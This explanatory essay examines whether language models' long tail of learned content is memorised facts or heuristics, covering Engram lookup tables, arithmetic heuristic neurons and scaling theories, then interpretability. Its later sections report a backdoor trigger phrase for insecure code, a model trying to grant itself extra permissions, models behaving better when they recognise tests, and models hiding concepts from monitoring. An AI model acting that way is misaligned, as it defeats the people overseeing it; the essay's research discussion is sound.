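With *d* as the dimension of the stream and σ as a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the last step is

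gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √d)

output = gate × Ve,

where K and V are trained matrices and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. A small further layer then mixes the outputs of nearby positions. The gate matters because a phrase can have several meanings and because unrelated phrases can collide in the table. In the examples that the researchers show, it opens at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

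Engram hashes a phrase, then looks it up in a table. Nanda and colleagues suspected that Pythia's early layers work the same way but couldn't confirm it. Engram handles only short phrases, so a five-token name has no row of its own in the table.

To compare designs fairly, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same text. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The other had fewer experts and used the 5.7 billion parameters this saved for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15.

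| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (multi-subject exam) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

A memory for names and phrases thus helped reasoning more than it helped simple recall. The two models have the same number of parameters, so by Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements they should have room for roughly the same number of facts. But an ordinary model needs several layers to turn "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. A table can supply something similar at once, which frees those layers for other processing. Cheng and colleagues found that, at the ends of names, the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about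 layer 12 of the other model.

The table can't replace the experts entirely. In smaller models with a fixed total size, the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token and leaving the rest to the experts. Giving the table much more made predictions worse.

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the tables in the trained model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, with TriviaQA lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, it kept 81% to 93%. The loss on the factual tests was much larger than the tables' share of the parameters, which is about 21%. Merullo and colleagues found the same contrast between recalling an answer and finding it in a text, using a different model and method.

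Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. They acknowledge that the rest of the model never learned to work without the tables, which makes results on mixed tasks hard to interpret. The same problem affects the factual tests. Like the Obama neuron in Qwen, a row for Princess Diana could hold her attributes or only an address, and removing it would make the model fail in both cases. Copying one person's row into another's place wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because an address would be copied just as attributes would. A better test would be to write random new facts into the rows with a formula, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with embeddings, and check whether the unchanged layers could read them.

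Other models keep their knowledge outside the network. One is PlugLM, from 2023, which Cheng and colleagues group with designs that separate storing knowledge from processing it. Its external memory is a table of keys and values that people can edit or extend without expensive retraining. Correct answers from new entries would show that the network can use facts it didn't learn in training. But an external store doesn't by itself keep facts out of the weights. If the network has also memorised a fact from its training text, deleting the entry may not make the model forget it.

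## Whether the long tail of heuristics is a long tail of memorised content

When a model keeps names and set phrases in a separate table, as Engram does, researchers still have to explain billions of other weights. A common pessimistic view is that these weights hold a huge collection of heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that applies to a limited class of inputs, including ones the model hasn't seen, and raises the chance of a right answer without guaranteeing it. "People with Korean-sounding names probably live in Korea" is an example. If a model consists of millions of such rules, describing it would mean listing them one by one, so the description would have to be long.

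An optimist can reply that most of this tax code is really a phone book. The tail is long because the world contains so many facts, and a fairly small set of procedures uses them all. The reply has four premises:

1. Most of the separate things a model has learned help with only a tiny share of its predictions.
2. Most of these rarely used items are stored values, such as birthplaces and founding years.
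3. A stored value has to be listed, but there is nothing further to explain about it.
4. The procedures that find and use the values are few, because many values share them.

The pessimist accepts the first premise too. The third premise is true of the values themselves, but an entity may also need its own address or index entry, which makes the list longer. The best evidence for the fourth comes from small networks, where a frozen selector worked on new random facts. In large models, many relations share extraction machinery, but nobody has a compact account of the lookup step. The second premise matters most here, and nobody has tested it directly.

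The pessimist's claim also needs a way to tell a heuristic from a fact, or it is meaningless. With no limit on the number of rules, any computation counts as a bag of heuristics, even looking up a number in a phone book, which takes one rule per subscriber.

### Four tests

Four tests help to classify an item in the tail:

- **New cases.** Does it help with cases that were absent from the training data? A case here means a new entity or problem. A model that has stored Michael Jordan's sport can answer new wordings of the question, but the stored fact doesn't help with an unknown athlete.
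- **Swapping.** Can someone replace its content and leave everything else working?
- **Combination.** Does it work with other items to produce answers that none of them gives alone?
- **More data.** Does more training text keep adding items of the same kind?

For comparison, an induction head is a clear case of a general procedure. If a text mentions Marie Curie and "Marie" comes up again, this attention head finds the earlier "Marie" and copies the "Curie" that followed it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the mechanism content-agnostic because it works equally well on random tokens.

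| Test | Stored fact | Heuristic | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with new cases | No | Within its class | Throughout the task |
| Has replaceable content | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Combines with other items | Through a procedure that uses it | By adding to their evidence | By working on their outputs |
| More data adds more like it | As long as there are new facts | Until rules cover the subject | Rarely |

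### Arithmetic by vote

The clearest examples of heuristics come from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000 and so must produce the whole answer in one step. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP neurons at that position raise the scores of likely answers, starting about halfway up the network.

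Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, for instance by firing when the first number is even.

A few such rules can single out an answer. Suppose one neuron favours even results, another favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, 16 are even, and only 158, 168 and 178 also satisfy the second rule. Of these, only 158 satisfies the third. The neurons only add to scores and don't eliminate candidates, so 158 wins because it gets the most support.

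Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a pattern, requiring an overlap of at least 60% between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fit the pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit it fell from about 95% to 66% on average, while accuracy on other prompts fell less. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of matching neurons.

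Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Belinkov (2025), one of the researchers, places the bag of heuristics between memorisation and generalisation in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, and suggests that the same may be true of language models beyond arithmetic.

Rough description lengths show what "between" could mean. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that total 1,000 or less. If the answers were arbitrary, listing them would take

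501,501 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 5 million bits.

The study examined 3,200 neurons for each operation. If each neuron's rule takes 20 bits to describe, enough to specify both ends of a range, the bag takes 64,000 bits, not counting how strongly each neuron responds. That is far shorter than the table but far longer than a program for column addition, which takes only a few hundred bits.

We can't tell which of these the model uses from the size of the network, because it has enough room for a memorised table. In Llama 3 8B, 3,200 neurons have about 39 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could store the entire addition table about 15 times over. But the neurons respond to regular patterns across all the pairs of numbers, which is evidence against a memorised table because neurons that stored arbitrary entries would not be expected to do this.

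These neurons combine, and they pass the test of new cases because a range or remainder covers many pairs of numbers. They do badly on swapping, because adjusting a range neuron to change the answer to one sum would affect many others. More training data seems to refine a limited set of patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons that remained at the end of training already provided, on average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints. So these are real heuristics, and the optimist can't classify everything narrow as a fact.

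### Are the rules pieces of an algorithm?

A list of thousands of rules may still have a shorter description. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some heuristic neurons are parts of circuits that process numbers digit by digit. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 responds to numbers ending in 4 or 9, so it may be a crude detector for the last digit. A neuron that responds to results from 200 to 290 may be tracking the higher digits. If most heuristic neurons fit this account, much of the list could be derived from a description of the digit circuits. The evidence so far is a small exploratory analysis.

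Other researchers have found more direct signs of algorithms. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews studies that found attention heads for carrying digits, and evidence that some models arrange numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. These findings don't necessarily contradict the bag-of-heuristics account. A rotation repeats at regular intervals, so a neuron that responds to one would look like a remainder detector.

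Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined whether a model needs a separate bag of heuristics for each way of writing a problem. They tested three Llama 3 models on arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and found a compact group common to all three formats. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

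For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The neuron overlap supports this, but the repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copied activations come from late layers in a run that was about to give the right answer and may simply transfer that answer. Still, the shared neurons suggest that a new format doesn't require an entirely new set of rules, so the description is shorter than a count of behaviours would imply.

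### Recall, cues and guesses

Heuristics also produce answers that look like recalled facts. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examines the 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues had based their conclusions about factual recall on these prompts. For 510 of them (42%), a cue such as the form of a name probably helped. The 2024 paper also counts 365 prompts about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the answer.

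They built new sets of prompts to study the differences. A prediction counted as a guess if it was a suitable kind of answer but changed when the prompt was reworded. To get predictions that must rely on heuristics, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have stored anything, and kept only confident answers that fitted a known bias. One such bias is based on the apparent origin of a name, and another on the prompt's wording, as when "was born in" prompts "London" whoever the person is. For exact recall, they required a correct and confident answer about a well-known subject, with no sign of a bias.

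In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing showed the familiar peak in the middle MLP layers at the end of the name only for exact recall. Blocking attention from the final position to the name reduced the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but had almost no effect on the heuristic set. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three sets in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the prompts came from sets that didn't show that pattern on their own.

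This is good evidence that some apparent recall uses other machinery, but the heuristic prompts have invented names and the recall prompts have famous ones, so part of the difference may reflect whether the model recognises the name. The filters also show only that a cue was available. A model can store Lindgren's birthplace and also use her name as a cue.

The 42% figure for heuristics is a share of prompts, not of what the model stores. One rule about Swedish names can answer hundreds of prompts, so a benchmark with many cue-based answers may need only a few rules. But each rule contains a list. To recognise a Swedish-sounding name, a model has to have learned that "Astrid" and "Lindgren" are common in Sweden, and those associations are as arbitrary as birthplaces. The heuristic is a short procedure attached to a table of names, and someone could replace the table without changing the procedure.

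### Why accuracy can require memorisation

If the tail is mostly memorised, one might expect better training to remove it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner that refuses to memorise will often be less accurate, even on examples it hasn't seen. Feldman defines how far a learner has memorised the label of a training example as

memorisation = P(right label after training on everything) − P(right label after training on everything else).

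If a network labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training set and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the score is 0.75.

The argument assumes that each category is a mixture of many subtypes, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species in many settings. Many of these subtypes will appear only once in a training set. Some of these single examples are outliers that won't help with later tests, but others come from subtypes common enough to appear in them. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it does best to memorise them all.

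Feldman works through a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are of items that occur only once. Each such example that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses gets a tenth of these examples right anyway, so ignoring them costs about

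0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07.

The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, so refusing to memorise raises this to about 22%.

The result applies only when the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label. Facts about people fit this condition well, because other people's birthplaces reveal little about Lindgren's, but grammar fits it poorly, because most sentences follow rules that other sentences also illustrate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports further theoretical support but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

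Feldman's argument gives the optimist a reason to expect a long memorised tail, but it also makes memorising harder to distinguish from learning a rule. A network that has memorised its only photograph of a rare bird may recognise other photographs of the same species. The example counts as memorised under the formula, yet it helps with new cases. *SoK* (2023), another survey, describes a continuum in which tail examples all tend to strongly influence how the model labels those same examples, but only some also affect its other predictions.

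*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised items can also help with new cases, because a model can combine rare items it memorised separately. For example, a model that has stored the birthplaces of two obscure scientists can say whether they were born in the same country, even if no text ever mentioned them together. The comparison is a general procedure, but the birthplaces are still arbitrary facts, so an item can be useful in new combinations without being a rule.

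### A long tail of skills

Feldman's tail consists of rare kinds of example. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that skills also have a long tail. They suppose that a model learns separate units, called quanta, in order of usefulness, and that each is either learned or not. By their definition, a quantum may retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill, so the theory by itself supports neither the pessimist nor the optimist.

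If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a model that has learned the first n of them has

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α).

This would explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, halving the avoidable loss requires

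2^(1/0.083) ≈ 4,000 times as many quanta.

They also derive how the number of quanta grows with the amount of training text, assuming that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each one. The number grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(1 + α), so ten times as much text has enough examples for about 8.4 times as many quanta. Such fast growth favours the optimist, because a tenfold larger corpus can easily contain eight times as many obscure facts but surely doesn't contain eight times as many rules of grammar. Rules for specialised subjects are a harder case, since new text also brings new games, legal codes and programming libraries.

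Their toy experiment shows that a long tail can consist of real rules. Each of 500 tasks asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. A few tasks are common and most are rare. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and once a network had learned a task, it could solve it on inputs it had never seen, so what it learned counts as a rule by the test of new cases.

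Yet the 500 rules can be described compactly, because each checks three bits and they differ only in which three. Specifying three bits out of 100 takes log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits, so one procedure and a table of about 8,650 bits describe all the rules. A tail of rules can therefore be a tail of stored content, provided that the rules share a template and their settings are arbitrary. The network itself may not use a shared procedure, however, and may instead implement each rule separately.

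To look for quanta in a language model, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. They used the smallest Pythia model and only tokens that it predicted well. Many of the 400 groups made sense. In one, the model had to predict the next number in a sequence, which is a procedure. Most of the others contained instances of a single token that the model predicted for a consistent reason. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against an expected −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the match is very loose, and the grouping doesn't show how many of the quanta are facts.

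Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as many quanta contributing to one prediction, which resembles the votes in arithmetic. They acknowledge that models may not learn in separate units.

### What later work changes

Several later papers keep the long tail but drop other parts of the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, but finds that networks should learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes alternatives, including one in which skills depend on each other.

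Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested such dependence in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, including forming plurals and naming capitals, and 38 tasks that combine simple ones. One combined task is to turn "write" into "WRITING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. Models usually learned a combined task after its parts. They also passed a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but that agreement disappeared when the threshold depended on each model's own best score.

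A few parts can combine to produce many behaviours, so a description of the parts can be shorter than a list of the behaviours. Fifty-three operations give 2,756 ordered pairs, each of which would be a separate skill in such a list. Some of what looks like a tail of narrow skills may come from these combinations. But Liu and colleagues designed their tasks to be simple and to fit together, so the results provide little evidence about the more obscure skills in the tail.

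*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models trained repeatedly on the same text. It assumes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills, so the number of quanta depends on the amount of distinct text as well as on model size. The same should hold for facts, since repeating a text doesn't add facts to it. Growth with more data alone therefore can't distinguish facts from rare rules, and one has to check whether the model keeps learning new procedures or only new settings for old ones.

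### Plurals, products and programming idioms

Irregular plurals look like stored content. Knowing that "foot" becomes "feet" helps little with new nouns, and someone could teach a model "foots" without disturbing the rest of its grammar. Because there is also a regular ending, forming plurals is what Google DeepMind researchers call memorisation with rules of thumb. Some smaller patterns are also heuristics with their own exceptions: "cactus" can become "cacti" and "fungus" becomes "fungi", but "virus" becomes "viruses". Irregular plurals are arbitrary content, but unlike birthplaces they don't form an endless tail, because once a model has read enough English, more text adds almost none.

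A multiplication table is harder to classify. Each entry follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the table is highly compressible, but schoolchildren memorise the 45 products of pairs of digits from 1 to 9 and use them in long multiplication. Knowing that 7 × 8 = 56 doesn't give the answer to any other entry, yet the 45 products and a procedure for carrying are enough to multiply numbers of any length. A child taught that 7 × 8 is 54 could still do long multiplication, but would make the same error wherever that product came up. Replacing an entry in this way would distinguish a model that looks up products from one that relies on range and remainder neurons, which has no single entry to replace.

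A network can also memorise entries in a table early in training and later compute them with a rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the training examples and did badly on others, then learned to represent numbers as rotations and add the angles. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on new sums, while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. The full table has 12,769 entries and would take about 87,000 bits to list as arbitrary values, while the rotation method has a short description. Whether an item is a fact or a rule therefore depends on how a particular network handles it, not just on the subject.

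Programming idioms pass all four tests. In PHP, the function that searches a string takes the text first and the search term second, while the function that searches a list takes the search term first. Nothing explains the difference, and each order takes one bit to store. But a programmer who knows the order can use the function in any number of new programs. PHP's designers could have reversed the order, and only that bit would have changed. Idioms combine freely, and every new library adds more.

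This is probably the pessimist's best example, because the tail keeps growing and its items apply to new cases. The optimist can reply that most of the growth consists of names, argument orders and defaults. "Call a function with its arguments in the stored order" is one procedure, however many functions there are. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since a model with a million narrow rules can still have a fairly simple structure if those rules are a few hundred templates with different values filled in.

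### Three readings of the evidence

The view that the tail is mostly content is best supported when the tail is measured in stored bits. More text keeps adding new facts long after it stops adding new grammar. The factual capacity of models of a given size has hardly improved over time while their scores on reasoning tests have risen, as one would expect if much of what they store can't be compressed. The main weakness of this evidence is that it is all indirect. Nobody has taken a random sample of what a large model has learned and sorted it to see how much is content.

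The view that the tail is mostly real heuristics is better supported if one counts predictions. Cues probably help with a large share of correct answers to factual prompts, and most tokens seem to draw on several contributions. Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with thousands of neurons that implement partial rules, even though arithmetic has an exact and very short algorithm, so subjects without such an algorithm may well need more. Merullo and colleagues also found that removing weights that few inputs use damaged arithmetic as well as recitation, which suggests that part of the tail does calculation.

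It is very uncertain how much of a model such rules take up, because simple calculations give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. At 64,000 bits per operation, 250,000 such bags would fit in the 16 billion bits that an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. But the neurons for one operation contain about 0.5% of Llama 3 8B's weights, so about 200 such skills would fill the model if no two shared any weights. The neurons certainly have other uses, so the second figure is too low.

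Others would deny that there is a sharp border between heuristics and memorised content. Feldman's lone photographs, the Swedish-name cue and programming idioms support them, since each combines something arbitrary with some use on new cases. This seems right about individual items, but the question could still have an answer, because most items could lie near one end. A phone number, for example, is clearly memorised content.

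Measured in bits, the long tail is probably mostly memorised content. Heuristics matter much more to everyday predictions than their share of the bits suggests, because a typical heuristic is used far more often than a typical fact.

### A measurement that could separate them

Feldman's formula measures how much an example helps the model with that same example. To separate the three views, one would also have to measure how much it helps with everything else. Researchers could train a model with and without the passages that teach a given item, then compare how many bits the item saves when the model predicts new text:

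spillover = bits saved on other cases / bits saved on all cases.

New wordings of a fact count as the same case. A phone number would have a spillover of almost 0, and a rule for recognising Swedish names would have one near 1. The researchers would then weight each item by the bits needed to specify it, so that a rule doesn't count for more just because it is useful more often. Most of the weight will be close to 0 if the tail is mostly content, close to 1 if it is mostly heuristics, and spread across the whole range if there is no sharp border between the two.

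Idioms would still need a second measurement, because they have high spillover and arbitrary content. Researchers could give a group of functions new argument orders and check whether the model can learn them by changing only a small, separate set of weights. They could also repeat the analysis on progressively larger bodies of text to see whether the number of templates levels off while the number of stored values keeps rising.

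Retraining a large model for every item would take far too much compute. A more realistic version would use small models, remove items in groups and start with artificial text containing known numbers of random facts and random narrow rules. If the method couldn't recover those numbers, there would be little reason to trust its results on ordinary text.

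## What the separation would mean for reverse-engineering a model

Suppose someone made that measurement on a large model and found that most of its stored bits were facts, used by a modest number of procedures. Understanding the whole model would then seem feasible after all. Researchers could explain the procedures and treat the facts as a table, looking up entries as needed. They wouldn't have to read every entry, just as people can understand a telephone directory without reading it through.

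### Leaving the lookup as a black box

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed something similar after they failed to explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports. Researchers already treat the embedding matrix as a table, studying what a token's row represents without trying to derive its numbers. The team suggests treating the early MLPs the same way, as a "multi-token embedding" that turns a name into an entity representation. Researchers would then study how that representation encodes attributes and what later layers do with them.

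Describing a model as a lookup table from prompts to outputs would explain nothing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. The names of known entities are a far smaller set. The team also argues that the early layers take in little of the text before a name, so they can do little there except add facts about the named entity. Their tests only partly support this, because cutting off the earlier text still lost something, and the focus on nearby words faded gradually over the first ten of Pythia's 32 layers.

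Besides stored values, the box would contain whatever procedure combines "Michael" with "Jordan", and that procedure might have a short description. Nanda and colleagues accept leaving this procedure unexplained because they expect most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers. They admit that without understanding the mechanism, it is hard to verify that one has found all the facts the early layers add. As a partial check, they suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This would miss rare facts, because a fact that saves 20 bits on one token in a billion changes the average loss by only 0.00000002 bits per token.

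The team took its failure as meaningful evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, but not as a reason to think interpretability is much less useful for safety. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" but said they were a useful push away from ambitious goals. Failing to find further structure in the lookup arguably doesn't matter if the lookup is only a table, but full understanding would require showing that it is, and the team couldn't.

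### When the content matters

Lawrence Chan, commenting on the work of Nanda and colleagues, hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on uninterpretable memorisation. Researchers might never learn how a model stores the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even what all those facts are, but they could still recognise the circuits that use them. Chan compared this to an older hope that a system's top-level algorithm will explain most of what it does. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, owes most of its strength to tree search and training against itself, and people can explain both without knowing what each weight does.

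A case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview supports putting the circuits first. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability, describes how researchers found features for security risks and unsafe code in cases where the model tried to give itself extra permissions on a computer. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. The researchers could read what the features represented, but to predict the effect of blocking them, they needed to know what later circuits did with them.

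A stored trigger phrase is a much harder case for Chan's hope. Someone who tampers with training data could teach a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The rule fits on one line, but the phrase is arbitrary content. Chan mentions a similar but harmless case, the canary strings that models can often recite, and doubts that sparse autoencoders would help with them. Querying the table doesn't work either, because a query needs the key, which here is the unknown phrase. If the trigger is three random words from a list of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates. Trying them all at a million a second would take about four years, and searching for a random 128-bit string would be infeasible.

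Whether researchers could recover a trigger phrase from a model's weights depends on how the model looks it up. If a single neuron's key matched the phrase, they might be able to read the phrase from the weights. If early layers scramble the phrase first, as the hash-and-lookup hypothesis proposes, researchers could test a guess but might not be able to work backwards to the phrase, much as a website can check a password against a scrambled copy. Without knowing the phrase, they could still look for the circuit that switches the model's behaviour and set an alert for when it activates. But they would have to find that circuit in the weights, because it stays inactive in every test that lacks the trigger.

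Hidden content is easier to find when it affects many prompts. A goal that shapes many answers, for example, gives investigators far more evidence than a phrase that may never come up. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and the fastest team used a sparse autoencoder.

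A model's knowledge of its own tests is a more encouraging case, close to what Chan hoped for. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, reports that misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector that represented awareness of being tested. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They didn't have to list the facts that the model used to recognise a test, presumably because many of those facts fed one shared representation.

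The method has limits, though. In Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the same kind of representation modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour and had limited effects on others, including deception. *The Story So Far* points out that these results can't show whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. The more definitive solution was to write less obvious tests, which requires some idea of which details give a test away, and those details are stored content.

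Suppose instead that a model has stored a false conviction for fraud against a real doctor. Studying the circuits would not reveal the error, because the machinery is working correctly: the lookup that returns the conviction is the same one that returns "basketball" for Michael Jordan. Querying does work here, because the doctor's name is a known key. Checking 20 attributes of a million people takes 20 million queries, which is easy to automate, but each answer must be compared with a trustworthy record. Models also store some facts that direct questions don't retrieve, so the check could miss a false one that another wording would later bring out. This case doesn't refute Chan's hope, which concerned dangerous capabilities, but someone responsible for a model's output about people can't ignore the table.

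*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* reverses the priority. It argues that perfectly understanding a model's picture of the world seems sufficient for robust alignment, and is more realistic than understanding its heuristics, goals and thoughts as well. It predicts that this picture will form a separate module, with many parts in a consistent format. In current language models, some relations do share a format that a linear map can read, but editing a single fact can also damage reasoning, so the store is hardly a separate module.

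### Excluding hidden structure

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of fully understanding a model in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong, while printing a few values at a time gives a partial and often misleading picture. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

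Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from a written explanation and checking whether the model gets worse. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, but circuits have become much simpler. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 to explain how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trains new, sparser models instead of explaining existing ones.

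A commenter objected that the goal is unattainable on any strict reading. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the system, that person would have to know all the detail that AI systems inherit from the world. If the person may look up details, being certain of an answer still requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. A weaker standard would accept good but fallible arguments, but the commenter finds even these hard to make in practice and sees little reason to call work that relies on them ambitious. The commenter still wants most of these research programmes to continue.

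A clean separation would answer the first part of this objection, because most of the world's detail would be in the table. It wouldn't meet the demand to exclude hidden structure, because a researcher would still have to show that the supposed table contains only entries. The size of the unexplained part is a poor guide to whether it matters. The five MLPs in the athlete study have room for about 520 million bits, so even if researchers accounted for 99.9% of that, the remainder could hold eight bags of arithmetic heuristics at 64,000 bits each.

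Nanda once hoped to use this kind of argument to show that a model isn't deceptive, because the part left unexplained would be too small to contain the deception. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described giving up that hope. Nanda now doubts that any method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them.

Designing the separation into a model would help more than discovering it afterwards. A row in an Engram table is just a vector, so researchers would know without reading the table that no row can run a procedure. But the rest of such a model still stores facts among its other weights, and those weights might also run procedures.

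### The obstacles that facts don't explain

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team explains why it stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and turned to problems with measurable results. It lists several obstacles to the larger goal. If researchers could set every fact aside, some of these would probably shrink, but most would remain:

| Obstacle | With every fact set aside |
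|---|---|
| Superposition, especially across layers | Smaller, but still present |
| Approximation error in sparse autoencoders | Possibly smaller |
| Self-repair | Still present |
| Sampling, long interactions and tool use | Still present |
| Cost of models built to be interpretable | Probably still high |

Nanda and colleagues observed that facts are a large part of the reason to expect superposition, because there are always more facts to learn and a model rarely needs two athletes' sports at the same token. Removing facts should therefore reduce superposition to some extent. The same reasoning would still apply to rules for rare situations, such as the conventions of an obscure programming library.

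The approximation error is the part of a model's internal vectors that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild from its features. The Google DeepMind team sees no sign of this error going away. If it consists mostly of details about obscure people and places, one could treat it as entries in the table that nobody has read yet. But nobody knows whether it does, and it could also contain a procedure.

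Self-repair has little to do with stored facts. When a researcher disables one component, others often compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component normally does. The objector to Gao's post also mentions negative heads, which lower the score of an answer that other heads raise. Self-repair and negative heads both make it hard to tell what any single component contributes, whether the model is recalling a birthplace or following an argument.

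Models now produce long runs in which they write out reasoning, call tools and act on the results, and each randomly chosen token becomes part of the next input. This creates a different problem, because a circuit that explains one token covers only a tiny part of such a run. A model that can search the web also depends less on the facts in its weights, so setting those facts aside would remove even less of the difficulty of reverse-engineering it.

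The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't claim it is useless. It was also responding to opportunities, since newer models show behaviour worth investigating and partial understanding had already proved useful. Under Gao's post, another commenter replied that pragmatic methods are limited, because using them against bad behaviour encourages models to hide it. *The Story So Far* describes one way this could happen. If training penalises a model for using one direction to represent a concept, the model may learn to represent it along another. This is a good reason to keep some ambitious research going, whether or not facts can be separated from the retrieval machinery.

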